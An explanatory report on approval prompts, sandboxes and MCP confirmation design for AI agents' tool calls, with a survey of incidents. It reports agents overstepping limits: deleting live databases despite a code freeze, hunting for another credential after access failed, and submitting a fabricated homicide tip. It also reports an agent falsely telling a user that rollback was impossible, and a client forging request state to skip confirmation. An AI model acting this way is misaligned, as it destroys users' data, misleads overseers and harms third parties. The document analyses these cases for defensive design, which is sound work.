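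Even with the scope stated, Codex also approved 16 of 30 forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk in one run. In explaining 15 of those approvals, it mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in size. The shop's harness should therefore check authorisation separately, before comparing costs.

Automatic review can be cheap enough to use on many more calls than a person could read. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives the reviewing model a report of what changed. In one test, a database update the user had requested also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the update, but the sandbox report showed the deletion. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and model use cost about 2 cents per task.

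A shop can run an agent's proposed `UPDATE` on a copy of its database and count the changed rows. If the customer asked for one change and the query alters 4,000 orders, the harness can refuse the call without interrupting anyone. A sandbox cannot preview every effect of a refund, though.

### What a useful prompt shows

Most approval prompts in current products are a single line showing the raw command, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a user who understands the command may not know its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, the paper attributes 31 partly to uninformative prompts and 80 partly to automatic approval after users had turned prompts off.

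Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, with 20 people using each. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to that auditor. The recipient is permitted, but the file contains the raw invoice rows.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
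| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last prompt quotes the user's original restriction, gives the exact tool and arguments the software recorded, states the combined effect of the steps so far, and links to the evidence. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, prompts that stated it led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

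Even the prompt with the fewest unsafe approvals is not always worth its extra time. At 30 euros an hour, stating the consequence costs 14 cents more than the short description and catches another 31% of errors, so it pays once the expected loss exceeds about 46 cents. For a large refund, a prompt might look like this:

```
Customer's request: "One of the ten lamps arrived broken."
Action: refund 390 euros on order A-10611.
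Effect: pays back all ten lamps.
Recovery: the shop can cancel the refund until midnight.
```

The second and third lines are accurate, and the first makes the mistake obvious. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action is reversible and letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. If the employee rejects only the amount, the agent can propose 39 euros. If the customer wants a new lamp, the employee should be able to rule out any refund.

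### How a tool can ask in the middle of an MCP call

The harness can prompt a person before it sends a call, but sometimes only the server can detect the reason to ask. For example, a payment server may find that a refund is unusually large for the order. Before July 2026, an MCP server could send the client a question while keeping the original call open. This was difficult for services that ran many copies of a server, because the answer had to reach a copy that still had the call's state.

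The current method, described in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, ends the first request and starts another:

1. The client sends the `issue_refund` call.
2. The server checks the call and returns a question without moving any money.
3. The client gets an answer from a person.
4. The client sends the original call again, with a new request ID and the answer attached.
5. The server checks the answer and pays the refund.

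In step 2, the server's result could be:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund 390 euros for all ten lamps in order A-10611?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
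          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "protected text that only the server can interpret"
}
```

The payment server doesn't have the customer's message about one broken lamp, so the harness should display that message next to the server's question.

The `requestState` field lets any copy of the server continue the work. The client must return it unchanged, but a hostile client could alter it. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a client that changes the recorded step from 1 to 2, skips the confirmation and substitutes a different file to delete. If the state affects what the server will do, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject it if the check fails.

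The server should also tie the state to the caller and the call's main arguments, and make it expire soon. Otherwise, someone could use approval for a 39-euro refund to obtain one for 390 euros. A client could still submit the same approved call twice before the state expires, so the server also has to record which approvals it has used. None of these measures proves that a person answered, because someone could program a client to return `"confirmed": true` every time.

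A server may ask a person only if the client has declared support for such questions. If the client hasn't, Körbächer recommends that the server cleanly refuse destructive operations. The server should also ask before doing anything with a side effect, because its code starts again from the beginning when the second call arrives.

### Sandboxes or confirmations?

Developers disagree about how much to rely on asking a person to confirm a call. Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on tool annotations describes developers of autonomous agents who consider confirmations a hindrance and rely on sandboxes, and companies that want more detailed labels to guide their controls.

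A sandbox's limits apply even when nobody is paying attention. A coding agent that can reach only a copy of one project can't delete the company's other files, even if the person approving its calls is too tired to check them carefully. Constant confirmation also removes much of the benefit of delegating work. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

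Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because developers have to configure each new capability, and access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. A sandbox is much less useful if someone gives the agent a payment password.

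A person asked to confirm a call may know things no sandbox can check, such as whether the customer wanted a replacement. Confirmation helps only if the prompt contains enough information and the person reads it.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of work in mind. A sandbox reduces `L` by keeping effects away from anything valuable, while a confirmation catches a share `q` of the errors. A coding agent can do most of its work before anything leaves the sandbox, so a developer can review the finished change once. The support agent's refunds and emails have to take effect outside a sandbox to be useful. The shop could let the agent analyse sales on a copy of the database without asking for confirmation, and use spending limits and occasional confirmations for refunds.

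Experienced users of Claude Code seem to choose a third option, watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic found that newer users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. A user can interrupt a coding agent halfway through a long task, but a refund call may finish in a second, so the shop has to ask before running it.

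## Incidents in which tool calls destroyed data or reached outsiders

Most of the best-documented accidents with tool calls involve coding agents, which can run commands on a developer's computer or cloud account. In five of the six cases compared in the table, the agent destroyed data, and in the sixth it sent false information to the police.

| Case | Call that did the damage | Well formed? | What the agent got wrong | What was recovered | A check that would have helped |
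|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Moving files to a new folder | Yes | The folder did not exist | Reportedly nothing, though one file survived | A move tool that refuses to overwrite |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleting a live database | Yes, since it ran | It ignored a freeze, then called a rollback impossible | The data | Separate test and live databases |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | `rm -rf` with four targets | Yes | One target was the user's home directory | Probably little | A sandbox limited to the project |
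| PocketOS, April 2026 | `volumeDelete` | Yes | It guessed what the deletion would affect | The data, with the host's help | A token that cannot delete storage |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | `prisma migrate diff` | Yes | It treated the live database as disposable | Unclear | Working on a copy |
| Police tip, July 2026 | Submitting a web form | Yes | It invented a sighting | Nothing to restore, but the tip never reached the police | Blocking form submissions |

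The evidence is strongest for Replit, PocketOS and the police tip, because a second party confirmed each. The other three cases each rest on one user's account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, links to a session log the user posted in the Gemini CLI case. The maker of the database tool in the Supabase case confirms that its software can erase a live database in the way the user described.

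### One wrong target in a valid command

In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. According to the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the agent ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

`rm` deletes files, `-r` includes everything inside a folder, and `-f` skips confirmation prompts. The first three targets are folders in the project. The fourth, `~/`, is the user's home directory, which contains the desktop, documents and saved passwords. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, lists family photos and years of project files among the losses. The files were on a solid-state drive that used TRIM, which lets the drive clear deleted data and makes recovery unlikely.

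Claude later found the command in the log and said that the agent had included the home directory "accidentally" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The logged command is good evidence of what happened, but Claude's explanation is weak evidence of why the agent wrote it.

A shell tool's schema would accept this command like any other string, but a narrower tool that takes a list of folders could reject any folder outside the project. Asking the user to approve the raw command would be a weaker safeguard, since the user would have to notice two extra characters at the end of a routine line.

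A developer gave Claude Opus 5 write access to a live database hosted by Supabase. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page reports that on 28 July 2026 the agent was repairing the database's structure when it ran `prisma migrate diff`, and all 22 tables disappeared.

Prisma is a tool for changing the structure of a database, and this command compares two versions of that structure. To compare them, Prisma can use a disposable "shadow database", which it erases at the start of every run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead.

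Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow this, so developers have to supply an address in the `shadowDatabaseUrl` setting. The tool then erases whatever is at that address without asking for confirmation. In its documentation, Prisma warns developers not to use the same address for the main and shadow databases.

A command called "diff" sounds read-only, so a person would probably approve it when prompted. A type check would not help either, because both addresses are valid strings in the same format. Prisma could compare the two settings in its own code, but that would miss a live address that appears only in the shadow setting. It would be safer to erase only databases that someone has explicitly marked as disposable.

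The agent may have needed permission to change tables, since the developer wanted it to repair them, but it could have had that permission on a copy. In a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, the developer complained that older and "dumb" models had never wiped the database. One accident doesn't show that the newer model is more dangerous, especially as the older models may never have run this command.

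### A failed step that the agent took as done

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that works through a computer's command line. In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The reports in the AI Incident Database describe the following steps:

1. The agent recognised that it could not rename the folder it was working in, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
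2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, but the command failed.
3. It continued as if the folder existed and moved the files to it.
4. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*.

The fourth step probably happened because Windows can treat the folder name in a move command as a new name for the file if the folder doesn't exist. The next file moved then gets the same name and replaces the first.

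*I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, by anuraag2601, quotes a different explanation from the agent, which told Gupta that the files had gone to "an unknown location" and that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that is true, the agent could move files to places it could not search afterwards. A harness should let an agent read every location it can write to, so that it can check the results of its calls.

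The move commands were valid and would have been harmless if the folder had existed. Checking for the folder before the first move would have prevented the loss. A move tool that refuses to overwrite files would be more reliable, because it protects them even when the agent skips that check. With such a tool, the first file might have ended up with a strange name, but the others would have stayed where they were.

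### Permissions wider than the task

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups on the same storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

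Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* summarises Crane's account of the deletion. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials during a routine task and searched local files for another way to get access. It found an API token, a string that authorises requests to Railway, and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. Someone had created the token for managing web domains, and PocketOS hadn't realised that it also allowed deletions.

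Reports conflict on how the agent got this access. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) repeats Crane's statement that the agent found the token in an unrelated file. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* instead describes an agent that "was allowed to operate with production-level access".

Both descriptions may be partly right, because an agent can use any password or token in a file it can read, whether or not anyone meant to grant that access. But the remedy depends on how the agent got access to live systems. If PocketOS had granted it on purpose, the company could simply withdraw it. If the agent found the token by searching, the company also has to remove such secrets from its project files and replace broad tokens with narrow ones.

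When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be cautious about details that come from the chatbot. A model writes such an explanation after the event, using the text in its context, so even a convincing one may give the wrong reason for the tool call.

Replit's agent, which builds web applications, also had access that its task did not require. The investor Jason Lemkin had been working on an application with it for nine days when the agent deleted a database of business executives' contacts. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything because of a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

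The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent's database access had not changed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to Fortune (2025), announced an automatic separation of development databases from those used by live applications. Replit also began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Either measure would still work if the model ignored an instruction, provided that Replit enforces it outside the model.

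### Recovery after the deletion

After deleting the data, Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin said he tried the rollback anyway and it worked.

Accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune credits Lemkin, while an article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Masad described the recovery feature as a "one-click restore", and The Stack criticised Lemkin for believing the agent.

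That criticism is a little harsh, because a user who has just lost a database has good reason to ask the agent what can be saved. But a user who accepted the agent's answer might have rebuilt everything by hand or let the backup expire. The harness should get a list of what can be restored from the backup system and show it directly to the user. If the shop's agent deletes staff notes, for example, the tool's result could include the time of the last backup and the name of an employee who can restore it.

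PocketOS's most recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, which made its problem more serious. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in after Crane's post spread online and helped restore the data within an hour, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway could therefore reverse the deletion, but PocketOS and its agent could not.

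Railway has since added a delay before deletions take effect. This is a good remedy because nobody can stop a mistake that takes nine seconds, but a company will probably notice within a day that its database is missing. The delay also works against mistakes that nobody predicted, though it can fail if the same token lets an agent cancel the waiting period.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages described the murder and included a form for tips.

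A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a homicide tip through a real form, and the submission was valid, but the model had made up the sighting it reported. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and offered to be contacted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

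Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out forms in general. A ban on destructive actions does not clearly cover sending a tip, because a tip only adds something, as a refund or an email does.

The tip never reached an investigator because the website's records listed it as spam. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them, 81 days after the submission. They called the delay "unacceptable" and, in a statement quoted by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

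Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems accurate for the tip, but only because the website's spam filter caught it.

Adding "do not submit forms" to the prompt would probably have prevented this tip. Blocking the browser from sending form data would have been more dependable, and the test could have used copies of web pages. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

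The same report describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours "persistence", meaning the model looks for a way around an obstacle instead of stopping. The police tip fits this description poorly, since no obstacle stood in the model's way. The PocketOS agent showed persistence when it searched for another credential after its own did not work. A harness can limit such searches by keeping other credentials out of the agent's reach and by ending the task when a service refuses access.

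### Were malformed calls to blame?

In all six cases, the receiving software accepted the call and carried it out as written. Because the harm did not come from malformed calls, stricter schemas are not the obvious remedy.

This partly reflects how people find out about accidents. When a database rejects a malformed deletion, the data stays in place and nobody writes about it. Any collection of damaging calls will therefore contain few malformed ones, however often models produce them. The six cases can't show that valid calls are more dangerous on average, but they suggest that checking only the form of these calls would not have prevented the damage.

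In four of the cases (Replit, PocketOS, the deleted home directory and the Supabase database), the agent made a valid call on the wrong target, with permissions that were too broad for the task. In the Gemini case, the agent needed permission to move the files, so the main problem was its false assumption about the folder. In the police case, the harness chose the page, and the model should not have sent anything to it.

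Another report may involve a malformed command. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user Saw_Moe quotes an agent that tried to delete a folder called `[id]` and deleted the whole web application instead. The agent gave the command as `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, which tells Windows to delete a folder and its contents but doesn't name the folder.

Windows normally rejects that command, so the agent's message may have left out part of it. Or one program may have misread the brackets or quotation marks before passing the command to the next, in which case a badly formed command caused the damage. Either way, the call would have passed the tool's schema. Shells are riskier than most APIs in this respect, since they may still act on part of a command that the model wrote incorrectly.

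Narrower permissions would have prevented or reduced the damage in most of the six cases. Asking a person to confirm the call would have been less dependable, unless the confirmation prompt stated the consequence, such as "This will erase 22 tables in the live database".

### What a few publicised cases cannot show

Some widely reported incidents may not have involved an agent. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a Swedish newspaper's report, based on unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted an edited season of the reality show *The Challenge*. TV4, the broadcaster, confirmed a technical failure but knew nothing about an AI agent. Tom's Hardware covered the story for an international audience in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

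TV4 then investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" at the production company, "not AI" (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) adds that a backup had failed but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. Unless better evidence appears, this incident should not count as one caused by an agent.

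Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. Two TechRadar articles covered the claim, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The claim comes from a single Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the articles are not independent evidence. The reported numbers don't establish whether the files mattered or whether the user had a backup.

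Reports of such incidents keep appearing. Gil mentions two users who said in July 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a live database and most of the files on a Mac. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described the loss of a year's lecture notes. A growing number of reports could mean that agents are making more mistakes, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested in such stories.

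Publicised cases also tend to involve damage that people notice quickly. A developer notices 22 missing tables at once and may post about them the same day. A wrong refund of 39 euros is much easier to miss, and newspapers would have little reason to report it. Companies may also keep serious incidents private. The published cases could therefore overrepresent dramatic deletions and miss most of the harm.

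Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides both for a different kind of accident, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

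Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million.

The second rate is more than 2,000 times lower than the first, although it includes one more incident. Most of the added transcripts came from runs in which such an accident was much less likely or impossible. Neither figure would help the shop estimate how often its support agent will send a wrong refund. For that, the shop would have to check a random sample of its own refunds against what each customer had asked for.
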